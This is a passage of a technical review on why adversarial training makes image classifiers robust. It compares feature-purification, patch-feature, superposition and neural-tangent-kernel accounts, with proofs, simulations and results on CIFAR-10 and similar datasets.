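The bound holds for every choice of coefficients, so neither more data nor adversarial training can help the kernel. It also covers polynomials of any constant degree. The adversarially trained network is robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius about $1/k^{1.76}$. For $k=10$, the radii would be $10^{-100}$ for the kernel and 0.017 for the network.

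A linear function $p(x)=v^\top x$ shows how the proof works. Let $\|v\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by $\tau$ in the most harmful direction can change the output by $\tau\|v\|_1$. Now take 1,000 inputs whose active coordinates don't overlap, with no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. The absolute values of their outputs add up to at most $\|v\|_1$, so their average is at most $\|v\|_1/1000$. With $\tau=0.01$, the attack changes the output by at least ten times this average. The same perturbation therefore gives most of these inputs and their mirror images $-x$ the same predicted label. Since $x$ and $-x$ have opposite correct labels, the function gets at least one of each such pair wrong, which leads to the error of one half.

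For the tangent kernel, Allen-Zhu and Li add a little Gaussian noise to the attack. Averaged over this noise, the on/off gates become smooth functions, and $p$ behaves like a polynomial of constant degree. They show that a single dense perturbation can again outweigh the contributions of most sparse inputs. Their intuition is that such functions can't ignore weak signals while responding normally to strong ones. The kernel also has thresholds, but they apply to random combinations of all directions instead of to one direction at a time.

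The constants restrict this theorem severely. One step requires $\tau^{100000(C+1)}\ge1/d$, so $c_6$ must be below 1/200,000. For the trained network's radius of $1/k^{1.76}$ to exceed the kernel's $d^{-c_6}$, $k$ must be below about $d^{0.0000028}$. Even $k=2$ then requires $d$ to have more than 100,000 digits.

The proofs of the kernel separation and of ordinary training's failure also cover different ranges of $k$. The kernel separation needs $k$ to be an extremely small power of $d$, while the proof that ordinary training fails needs $k$ above about $d^{1/3}$. The main text states the $\ell_\infty$ failure of ordinary training for a much wider range, but the appendix proves it only above that threshold. At $k=d^{0.36}$, the paper proves that linear rules are far less robust than the trained network, but it proves no such result for the tangent kernel. The intuition about weak signals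 may well extend to the tangent kernel at this $k$.

### Why the convergence proofs still hold

The lower bound concerns the robust error on new inputs, while the theorems of Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues bound only the training loss. This difference doesn't fully reconcile the results, because the pairing argument in the lower bound's proof also applies to a training set of $\sqrt d$ inputs with non-overlapping active coordinates and their mirror images. On those training points, too, every function of the form $p$ fails under attack about half the time.

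The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not conflict with the sparse-coding result, because it bounds the attack in a different norm. It requires the attacker's Euclidean radius to be less than half the distance between training points. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of $d^{-c_6}$ lets the attacker move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $d^{0.5-c_6}$, which is almost $\sqrt d$ times the input's length. The sparse inputs are much too close together to meet the theorem's condition.

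Gao and colleagues allow perturbation sets of other shapes, but their explicit width bound grows exponentially with $d$. The lower bound covers only widths up to a fixed power of $d$, so it does not apply to networks that large. It rules out robust kernels of polynomial size for one kind of data and attack, but not robust lazy networks in general.

### Weight changes in AlexNet and ResNet-34

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether practical networks change as the theory predicts. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-34, two convolutional image networks, on CIFAR-10 and compared each neuron's weights at random initialization, after ordinary training, and after the adversarial training that followed. They measured similarity by the absolute cosine between two weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors on the same line and 0 for orthogonal ones.

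They summarize the pattern with example thresholds. For most neurons, the trained weights have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.2 with the initial weights, while the weights before and after adversarial training have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8. The weights of different neurons have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.2 with each other. In the ResNet-34 experiment, the ordinarily trained weights gave more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained weights gave more than 65% clean accuracy and more than 42% robust accuracy.

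These results support the claim that adversarial training keeps much of what ordinary training has learned, but they are weaker evidence that it changes only a small part. With a cosine of 0.8, the part of the new weight vector orthogonal to the old one can be 60% as long as the whole vector. In the theory's example at $d=10^6$, by contrast, removing a mixture of length 0.14 gives a cosine of 0.99.

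The training schedule also favoured small changes. To study one ResNet-34 layer at a time, Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the whole network adversarially, then froze the layers below the chosen one and reset the rest. They gave the reset layers ordinary training, then adversarial training. They stopped the last stage once accuracy matched that of the original adversarially trained network, because individual neurons may change too much if it runs indefinitely. Robust accuracy after the ordinary training, which doesn't depend on this stopping rule, was still 0%, even though all the frozen layers had robust weights.

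In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the mixtures directly. They reconstructed images and adversarial perturbations as weighted sums of a network's learned features, using a method that favours few nonzero weights. With features from the first layer of an adversarially trained AlexNet, reconstructing an image took on average at most 4.05% of the available features, and it took more with features from ordinarily trained networks. Perturbations that fool ordinarily trained networks were also denser than those that fool adversarially trained ones, as the theory predicts. These results show that the fragile directions are dense relative to the robust features, but not that they arose in the way the proof describes.

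### Assumptions that carry the result

The threshold schedule matters most for the positive result. The robust rule depends on a threshold just below the strength of a typical active direction, and this threshold is set by hand in the training algorithm. Allen-Zhu and Li say that gradient descent would raise the biases on its own if the data contained enough noise in the individual directions, but they omit the proof. They also point to a wide residual network whose neurons fired more sparsely as training went on. The schedule matters less for the negative result, because ordinary training fails even with a well-chosen threshold.

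The setup also differs from practice in that adversarial training starts from an ordinarily trained network. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this start so that they could compare each neuron before and after adversarial training, which is very hard for two networks trained separately. The choice made little difference for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 45.7% from random weights and 46.0% from ordinarily trained ones, and for three other attacks the difference was at most half a percentage point. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid the mixtures from the start, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that the features develop in the same way.

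The orthogonality of the directions is partly a strength, because it rules out overlap between features as the cause of the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the results extend to fewer directions than coordinates and to nearly orthogonal directions. But images may well contain more features than pixels, and then no orthogonal set of directions can represent them all.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) argues that purification should also work with other activations that screen out noise and in deeper networks whose first layer is purified. Purification still depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are inactive in any given input. If all features are always active, they all contribute to the adversarial loss, and separating them in the hidden neurons brings no advantage. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise note that for some other data, such as certain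 mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels, ordinary training already gives the best possible robust accuracy.

The kernel comparison depends just as much on when one takes the kernel. The lower bound covers tangent features at random weights, which are unrelated to the directions in the data. After ordinary training, each winning neuron's gate opens for one direction, and an attacker within the allowed radius can't open it when that direction is absent from the input. One could therefore freeze these gates and remove the mixtures by changing only the coefficients of the tangent features. Allen-Zhu and Li don't discuss this kernel, but their decomposition of the weights implies that it can represent a robust classifier. In this model, the features from ordinary training would be enough for robustness if adversarial training chose their coefficients.

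## Data with separate robust and non-robust features

In the sparse-coding theory, each direction in the data is robust on its own, and only dense mixtures of these directions are fragile. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) instead studies data in which each class has a robust feature and a separate non-robust one. On this data, ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust feature, while adversarial training learns mainly the robust one.

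### Strong, sparse features and weak, dense ones

An input consists of $P$ patches, like small squares of an image, each with $d$ coordinates. Each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$, which are unit vectors along separate coordinate axes. Every patch shows one of the two:

$$x_p=\alpha\,u_y+\xi_p\quad\text{or}\quad x_p=\beta\,v_y+\xi_p,$$

where $\xi_p$ is Gaussian noise about as long as $\beta$. Li and Li compare the robust feature to a cat's ears, which stand out in a few patches, and the non-robust one to its fur texture, which is faint but nearly everywhere.

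The attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, which is above $\beta$ and well below $\alpha$. The attacker can therefore replace $v_y$ in a patch with another class's non-robust feature, but can only weaken $u_y$.

The theory also needs the weak patches to outnumber the strong ones by a wide margin:

$$\sum_{\text{strong patches}}\alpha^3\;\ll\;\sum_{\text{weak patches}}\beta^3.$$

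In Li and Li's simulation, each input has one strong patch with $\alpha=2$ and fifteen weak ones with $\beta=1$, so the sums of cubes are 8 and 15. If the robust feature were ten times as strong as the non-robust one, there would have to be more than 1,000 weak patches for each strong patch for their sum to be larger.

The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses. Its output for class $i$ is

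$$F_i(X)=\sum_{r=1}^m\sum_{p=1}^P\phi\big(w_{i,r}^\top x_p\big).$$

The activation $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative inputs, equals $z^3/(3\varrho^2)$ up to a small threshold $\varrho$, and then rises with slope 1. Filters that point only along $v_i$ or only along $u_i$ can each bring the clean loss close to zero, so the training process determines which feature the network learns.

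### Why ordinary training learns the weak feature

Write a filter for class $i$ as $w\approx A\,u_i+B\,v_i$, ignoring its other components. Below the threshold, the slope of the activation is $z^2/\varrho^2$. A strong patch produces the response $\alpha A$, so it increases $A$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha\,(\alpha A)^2=\alpha^3A^2$. Adding up the patches gives

$$\Delta A=c\,A^2\sum_{\text{strong}}\alpha^3,\qquad \Delta B=c\,B^2\sum_{\text{weak}}\beta^3,\qquad c=\frac{\eta\,(1-p_y)}{k\,\varrho^2}.$$

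Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ is the number of classes, and $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class.

Each alignment grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so a small advantage in speed becomes a large lead. If the sums are 8 for $A$ and 15 for $B$, and both alignments start at 0.01, $A$ is only 0.021 when $B$ reaches 1. By then the network fits the labels, so $1-p_y$ soon falls towards zero and $A$ stops growing.

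The theorem on ordinary training covers very large $d$, a fixed number of patches, a number of filters that grows only like a power of $\log d$, and polynomially many training examples. $B$ ends up on the order of $\log d$, while $A$ stays close to its random starting size of about $1/\sqrt d$. The clean test error goes to zero, and the robust error goes to one. The attack in the proof replaces $v_y$ with another class's non-robust feature in every weak patch. This attack doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it also works on other networks trained on the same data.

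### How the attack changes the update

During adversarial training, the attacker takes one gradient step of size $\tilde\eta$ to lower the correct output $F_y$, then clips every change at $\varepsilon$. If only one filter responds to the weak patches, the strength of $v_y$ in each of them falls from $\beta$ to

$$\beta-\min\Big\{\varepsilon,\;\frac{\tilde\eta\,\beta^2B^3}{\varrho^2}\Big\}.$$

The same formula with $\alpha$ and $A$ applies to the strong patches. The attack therefore does almost nothing to a feature until the network has learned it.

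The table shows one update calculated with the simulation's values, $\varepsilon=1.2$, $\tilde\eta=1000$, $\eta=0.1$, $\varrho=1$ and two classes. One filter contains only $u_y$ and the other only $v_y$. The network still gives each class a probability of about one half, so $c=0.025$.

| | Early: $A=0.01$, $B=0.01$ | Later: $A=0.02$, $B=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the strong patch after the attack | 1.996 | 1.968 |
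| Strength of each weak patch after the attack | 0.999 | 0 |
| Growth of $A$, ordinary training | 0.0000200 | 0.0000800 |
| Growth of $A$, adversarial training | 0.0000199 | 0.0000762 |
| Growth of $B$, ordinary training | 0.0000375 | 0.00375 |
| Growth of $B$, adversarial training | 0.0000374 | 0 |

At first, both kinds of training make nearly the same update. Once $B$ reaches 0.1, the attack erases the weak patches and $B$ stops growing.

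The attack never speeds up learning of the robust feature. When $A$ is large, the attacker uses the full radius on the strong patch and reduces its strength from 2 to 0.8, which cuts the growth of $A$ to $0.4^3$, or about a sixteenth, of its rate without the attack. The robust feature still dominates because $B$ stalls before the network can fit the attacked inputs, so the factor $1-p_y$ stays large and training keeps increasing $A$.

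In the simulation, this switch came after about 150 epochs. Before then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Afterwards, its alignment with the robust feature and its accuracy under PGD both increased.

### A gap in the robustness proof

The theorem on adversarial training states that the final network resists every allowed perturbation on nearly all new inputs. The proof doesn't establish this, because it leaves out an allowed attack in which the attacker adds $\varepsilon u_j$, the robust feature of a wrong class $j$, to every weak patch. With the simulation's numbers and equal alignments for both classes, the fifteen weak patches then contribute about $15\times1.2=18$ to the wrong class, while the strong patch contributes at most $2-1.2=0.8$ to the correct class.

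Larger values of $\alpha$ don't help as long as the density condition holds. The activation grows at most cubically, so the condition that makes ordinary training favor the weak feature also guarantees enough weak patches to outweigh the strong ones. In the simulation, no classifier can have a true robust accuracy much above 50%, because the point halfway between two inputs from different classes is almost always within 1.2 of both in every coordinate, and a classifier can give that point only one label.

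The proof also ignores the effect an attack can have through the random starting weights that remain in each filter. At $d=10{,}000$, an attacker who moves every coordinate by 1 can change a filter's response by about 80 through these weights, while $\log d$ is about 9. Melamed and colleagues found the same weakness in networks whose data leave some weight components untrained.

The comparison of growth rates is more useful than the theorem's final guarantee because it explains how an attack can stall one feature while letting training continue on another. The simulation shows this switch in a network that still has its random weights.

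### Checks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For real images, Li and Li adapted the reconstruction method of Ilyas and colleagues. They used images matched to an ordinarily trained network to represent non-robust features, and images matched to an adversarially trained network to represent robust features. They then measured how well newly trained networks classified each set. All figures are percentages.

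| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.56 | 0.04 | 88.11 | 44.61 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41 | 94.43 | 39.49 | 69.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.74 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 61.26 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28 | 45.13 | 10.88 | 67.88 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 96.84 | 0.16 | 73.91 | 65.38 |
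| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99 | 58.55 | 35.50 | 77.04 |

Adversarial training clearly suppresses non-robust features on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on them falls to about 10%, the chance level. The evidence that it builds up robust features is weaker. In the theory, ordinary training leaves the robust feature near its random starting size, but the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network already classified 61.26% of the robust images correctly, and adversarial training added less than seven percentage points. The image sets are also imperfect stand-ins for robust and non-robust features, since Crawford and colleagues got almost no robustness from training on such "robust" images.

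In a second test on CIFAR-10, Li and Li perturbed images to move their representation in a reference network towards that of another class, then tested them on separate victim networks. With an ordinary reference network, the attack made an ordinary victim classify cats as dogs in 71.41% of cases and an adversarially trained victim in 9.60%. With an adversarially trained reference network, the rates were 11.30% and 19.38%. Each victim was more vulnerable to changes in the kind of feature it had supposedly learned. The pattern was the same for dogs changed into cats, cars into planes and planes into cars.

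### Where the argument leaves the lazy regime

Each filter starts with length about 1, and its alignment $A$ with the winning feature rises from about $1/\sqrt d$ to order $\log d$. The argument depends on this movement, which is much too large for the lazy regime. $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^2$ because the activation's slope rises as the filter aligns with the feature.

A fixed tangent kernel keeps the slope from the start of training, so the growth of $A$ would stay proportional to the square of its starting value, however large $A$ became. In the example with sums 8 and 15, $A$ would gain 0.53 while $B$ gained 0.99, whereas in the network that learns features, $A$ gains 0.011. The kernel would learn both features at the same time, in proportions set by the data and the random start, without one suppressing the other.

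This is a difference in training dynamics. Li and Li don't prove a lower bound for kernels like the one Allen-Zhu and Li proved for sparse-coding data. They mention the tangent kernel only when discussing related work, and their theorems compare two trained networks with the same architecture. Nothing in the paper rules out that adversarial training might also shift a fixed-feature model's coefficients from $v_y$ to $u_y$.

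In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) motivate the move to feature learning by writing that Wang and colleagues had shown that the lazy regime is insufficient to explain robustness. But Wang and colleagues' theorem depends on a large random starting function, so it implies little about what a kernel without one could achieve on patch data.

### Dropping features in models of superposition

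Suppression can also happen when a network has fewer dimensions than features. A network in superposition stores these features as directions that can't all be orthogonal, so each active feature slightly activates others. This interference is small when few features are active, but an attacker can add many small activations whose effects accumulate.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied this in a model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them:

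$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In the models they compared, average interference was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training. They also examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few learned directions at a time, had smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, which they could not measure directly in real networks.

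*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, from August 2026, examined which features such a toy model drops. It made 30 of the 100 features robust by multiplying their values by 6.0, and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. It used four sparsity levels, with each feature absent from 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of inputs. Adversarial training ran for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks limited to a Euclidean radius of 10% of the average input length. A feature counted as dropped if its column of $W$ was shorter than 0.01.

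At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained model stored all 100 features.

The perfect match depends heavily on the chosen feature strengths. The 70 weak features supply only about 0.26% of the squared signal ($70\times0.2^2=2.8$, against $30\times6^2=1080$ for the strong ones), so the model loses almost nothing by ignoring them. At 90% sparsity, the attack radius is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. The model has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means weak, which the study calls an approximation of the definition for classifiers.

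Another experiment in the same study gave all 100 features the same strength, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. Interference alone may therefore be enough to make a model drop features, although the study picked the range of sparsity levels where this difference appears.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for fragility. In their small linear networks, PGD found almost the same perturbations as a formula based on the interference between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Dense mixtures, another source of fragility, arise without any superposition.

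### Suppressing features or cleaning them

Under feature purification, which Allen-Zhu and Li state as a general principle, adversarial training mostly cleans a small part of each feature. It neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. The patch data and the superposition models lead to the opposite result because they are based on different assumptions.

| | Sparse-coding data | Patch data | Superposition model with two strengths |
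|---|---|---|---|
| What is fragile | The sum of many tiny components | A whole feature, weaker than the attack | 70 whole features, each weaker than the attack |
| Cost of losing a whole feature | Lost information about the label | Almost none, since $u_y$ also gives the label | Almost none, since weak features hardly affect the loss |
| Start of adversarial training | Ordinarily trained network | Random weights | Random weights |
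| Effect of adversarial training | Removes mixtures and keeps the main directions | Stalls $v_y$ while $u_y$ grows | Leaves 70 features unstored |

Cleaning occurs when each feature withstands the attack by itself and dropping any of them would reduce accuracy, so training can remove only the mixture inside each neuron. Suppression occurs when the attack can overwhelm an entire feature and the network can do without it.

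Part of the disagreement is about the word "feature". Allen-Zhu and Li use it for a neuron's weight vector, while Ilyas and colleagues use it for any function of the input. In Ilyas and colleagues' sense, removing the dense mixtures also suppresses a non-robust feature, the function $(Mw_\star)^\top x$. Both theories therefore describe the suppression of a non-robust function. On sparse-coding data, every neuron contains a small part of that function, while on patch data a single filter can consist almost entirely of it.

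Experiments on real networks support parts of both accounts. The sharp drop in accuracy on non-robust images fits suppression. But ordinary networks already do fairly well on robust images, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that ordinary training learns much of the robust features. They also measured similarity between weights before and after adversarial training, which favours cleaning because replacing $v_y$ with $u_y$ in a filter would make the old and new weights nearly orthogonal. However, their training schedule favoured small changes, and Li and Li's theory doesn't cover adversarial training that starts from an ordinarily trained network.

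Neither suppression nor cleaning helps if the network can't represent the robust feature it needs. Lee and Chung built this limit into a patch model by forcing the weights to be orthogonal to the only robust feature in some inputs. They proved that when a more capable teacher network supplies confident labels for these inputs, the smaller network memorizes the noise in them, and this noise eventually overpowers the robust feature the network has learned. Their experiments suggest that real networks have such limits too. All 60 robustly trained copies of MobileNet-V2, a small image network, got the same 8,979 training images wrong, even at peak robust accuracy. For the much larger WRN-34-10, the number was 1,559.

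## How a practical network's kernel changes during adversarial training

Feature-learning theories predict that adversarial training changes a network's hidden features, while lazy theories assume it doesn't. In a network of practical size, researchers can check this by computing the empirical tangent kernel on a few hundred images after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The kernel changes a lot in the first epochs of both ordinary and adversarial training. How much it changes afterwards depends partly on the learning rate.

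### Five measurements

Let $K$ be the kernel matrix on $N$ images, with eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\dots\ge\mu_N$. A classifier has one such matrix $K_c$ for each class output, and $K$ is usually their average. Let $\langle K,K'\rangle$ be the sum of the products of matching entries, and let $\lVert K\rVert=\sqrt{\langle K,K\rangle}$.

| Measurement | Definition | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance | $1-\dfrac{\langle K,K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert}$ | How much the pattern of similarities differs, ignoring overall size |
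| Kernel velocity | Kernel distance between neighbouring epochs | How fast that pattern is changing |
| Effective rank | $\exp\big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\big)$, with $p_i=\mu_i/\sum_j\mu_j$ | Roughly how many eigenvectors share the kernel, from 1 to $N$ |
| Concentration on the top $p$ | $\sum_{i\le p}\mu_i^2\,/\sum_i\mu_i^2$ | How much the largest eigenvalues dominate |
| Class specialization | Similarity of $K_c$ to the labels of class $c$, divided by the average similarity of all class kernels to those labels | 1 if all class kernels are the same, higher if each fits its own class |

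If the kernel matrix for two images starts as the identity and training raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5, the kernel distance from the start is 0.106. The effective rank falls from 2 to 1.75, and the top eigenvalue's concentration rises from 50% to 90%. Multiplying the new matrix by 10 changes none of these numbers, so the matrix's norm has to be tracked separately.

In adversarial training, one can compute the kernel on clean images or on attacked ones, whose matrix also changes because the images themselves do.

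### An early turn, then near stillness

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, once normally and once against 20-step PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They kept the learning rate at 0.01 and used no data augmentation or penalty on large weights. In both runs, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training it rotated further and slowed much sooner, and after a few epochs it had almost stopped changing in direction or size. Under normal training the kernel kept growing, and its final norm was orders of magnitude larger. Results on MNIST were similar.

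They suggest that a robust model should be more conservative in treating two images as similar, which would keep the kernel's entries small. But the norm can also grow without any change in the features. In a ReLU network with seven layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by 1.5 leaves all predicted classes unchanged but multiplies the kernel by $1.5^{12}\approx130$. With a cross-entropy loss, ordinary training can lower the loss further by enlarging the weights in this way once the network has fitted the data.

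The kernel's concentration on its top 20 eigenvalues is more informative. It rose during adversarial training and stayed well above its level in ordinary training. The top-20 part of the kernel also rotated more than in ordinary training. Tsilivis and Kempe had found that robust features in infinitely wide networks mostly have large eigenvalues. They therefore conclude that adversarial training both changes the robust features and gives them more weight.

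This conclusion assumes that large eigenvalues also mark robust features in the trained network, which they did not test. It fits one MNIST result, in which training against one-step FGSM attacks left concentration lower than ordinary training did. They think this is related to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that is common in one-step adversarial training.

### A different kernel within 30 epochs

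In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tracked the kernels of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, mostly at radius 4/255, using 500 training images to compute each kernel. Under both kinds of training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. At 8/255, the difference was slightly larger and the adversarial kernel took longer to settle. Whether the kernel stops changing early, as it did in the six-layer network, may therefore depend on the radius and the architecture.

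In a third run, Loo and colleagues trained normally for 50 epochs and then switched to adversarial training. The kernel had settled by then, but after the switch it began moving again, towards the adversarial kernel. Its velocity rose only briefly and stayed far below its level in the first epochs. They conclude that the ordinary kernel resembles the adversarial one more than it resembles the random starting kernel. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that adversarial training keeps most of what ordinary training has learned.

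Loo and colleagues also generated images that best match each kernel's four leading eigenvectors. At random initialization, these images looked like noise, and after ordinary training they showed little more than edges. After adversarial training, they clearly resembled particular classes. Loo and colleagues take this as support for feature purification, but a few pictures of leading eigenvectors can't show whether dense mixtures have disappeared from the hidden weights.

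The adversarial kernel also had a higher effective rank, which is compatible with the greater concentration that Tsilivis and Kempe found. For example, a kernel with 20 eigenvalues of 10 and 480 of 1 has an effective rank of 345 and a concentration of 81% on its top 20 eigenvalues, while a kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues and 400 zeros has an effective rank of 100 and a concentration of 20%. Concentration is calculated from squared eigenvalues, so a long tail of small eigenvalues affects it less than it affects the effective rank.

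Finally, adversarial training gave lower class specialization on CIFAR-10. (With 100 classes, the calculation required too much compute.) Loo and colleagues suggest that adversarial training favours features that several classes share, though they say this needs more investigation.

### A third stage after the learning rate falls

In both studies, the kernel changes early and then barely changes, but neither study covers a longer run in which the learning rate drops. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. They compared ordinary training with three kinds of adversarial training at radius 8/255: PGD, FGSM, and PGD with temporal ensembling, which softens the labels using the network's earlier predictions.

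With all four methods, the kernel on clean images changed quickly for about ten epochs and then hardly moved until epoch 100. After the first cut in the learning rate, it changed sharply again and kept changing until the end. Li and colleagues do not explain this third stage. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* found that in ordinary training, larger learning rates align the labels more closely with the kernel's leading eigenvectors, so it would not be surprising if the cut in the learning rate affected the kernel here.

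Because of the third stage, the description of early kernel change followed by lazy training holds only until the learning rate drops. The third stage also coincides with robust overfitting, which begins after the first learning rate cut, according to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. The explanations by Fu and Wang and by Zhang and Li therefore assume a fixed kernel during a period when Li and colleagues observed it changing. But this change does not necessarily cause overfitting, because it also occurred with temporal ensembling, which avoids robust overfitting.

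Even the middle stage may not be lazy. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) found that in ordinary training, the kernel keeps changing at a constant velocity after its rapid early phase. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, found that these later changes stay within a narrow region but still matter. They trained networks normally, switched to a linearized model at various points, and continued to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even after step 2,000, when the fast early phase had ended. They also report a network with no clear division into phases.

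Li and colleagues used the three stages to save time by replacing attacked images with clean ones early in training. The table gives their results for temporal ensembling on CIFAR-10.

| Clean epochs before adversarial training | Training time, seconds | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.93% | 50.50% |
| 100 | 11,500 | 81.23% | 49.02% |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.43% | 47.20% |
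| 150 | 8,250 | 77.27% | 43.60% |

Skipping adversarial training for the first 100 epochs lowered robust accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so the early kernel change doesn't have to happen during adversarial training. Waiting until epoch 150 lowered it much more, but by then the learning rate had fallen for the second time, which slows all learning, not just changes in the kernel.

Li and colleagues report that all four methods reach the same kernel in the first stage and separate only in the third, which they say explains the small loss. Loo and colleagues had found different kernels well before epoch 100. The larger radius in the later study doesn't explain the disagreement, since Loo and colleagues saw a wider gap at 8/255. The early gap may be small compared with the differences that appear after the learning rate falls.

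The longer runs also show that effective rank does not indicate robustness. It was higher for the adversarially trained networks until epoch 100, but by the end the PGD, FGSM and ordinary networks had similar values, even though only the PGD network of the three was robust. Class specialization was correlated with robustness when measured on attacked images, with values near 1 corresponding to higher robustness, but not when measured on clean images.

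### Features shared between classes

A car and a truck both have wheels, so a wheel detector helps separate either from a bird. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied how much networks rely on such cross-class features during adversarial training. Their results, like the low specialization that Loo and colleagues found, suggest that robust networks share more features between classes, but Wei and colleagues measured sharing at the last layer.

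There, the output for class $i$ is $\sum_j W_{ij}\,g_j(x)$, where $g_j$ is the $j$th hidden feature and $W_{ij}\,g_j(x)$ is its contribution. Wei and colleagues averaged these contributions over attacked test images of class $i$, then compared the averages for each pair of classes by cosine similarity. Their class attribution similarity is the sum of the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes, so it can be at most 90 with ten classes.

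A PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, reached its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at epoch 108 of 200. Similarity rose until that epoch and then fell. The table gives robust accuracy for three training radii, with similarity in brackets.

| Checkpoint | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 36.9% (16.7) | 29.8% (15.6) | 23.8% (14.4) |
| Best epoch | 47.8% (25.6) | 38.7% (18.9) | 31.3% (17.5) |
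| Last epoch | 42.5% (9.0) | 34.1% (8.7) | 28.1% (8.4) |

Wei and colleagues propose that forgetting shared features causes robust overfitting. Early in training, both shared and class-specific features lower the loss. Later, a shared feature such as a wheel detector becomes harmful because it also raises the truck output on a picture of a car. The network then relies more on class-specific features, such as a horse's mane.

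Several other results fit this account. Similarity hardly changed between the best and last epochs at radius 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, or when the network learned from another network's softened outputs, which reduces robust overfitting. In one-step adversarial training, similarity dropped to 2.1 when catastrophic overfitting set in. Similarity also declined after the best epoch on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under Euclidean attacks, and in a vision transformer.

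But similarity doesn't determine robustness. At every radius in the table, the last network had much lower similarity than the network at epoch 10 and was still more robust. This evidence comes from comparing checkpoints, which also differ in many other ways.

### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues support their account with a model in which each of three classes has its own feature, and each pair of classes shares one. An image of class 1 contains its own feature $e_1$ and the shared features $s_{12}$ and $s_{13}$, all drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The other three features are zero. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to its shared ones, so that

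$$f_1=w_1e_1+w_2(s_{12}+s_{13}),$$

and similarly for the other classes. The attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon<\mu/2$.

When the classifier compares class 1 with class 2, $s_{12}$ cancels because both outputs contain it. The attacker lowers $e_1$ and $s_{13}$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises the matching features of class 2 by the same amount. The remaining lead over class 2 is

$$w_1(e_1-2\varepsilon)+w_2(s_{13}-2\varepsilon).$$

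The lead over class 3 has $s_{12}$ in place of $s_{13}$. The loss is minus the smaller lead, plus a penalty $\frac\lambda2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. On average, the smaller of two independent shared features is $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so training gives

$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi-2\varepsilon}{\lambda}\Big\}.$$

Adversarial training drops the features shared between classes once the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\varepsilon_0=\frac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi)$, but it always keeps the class-specific ones. Wei and colleagues also prove that smoothing the labels raises this threshold, because the training target then includes some output for the other classes.

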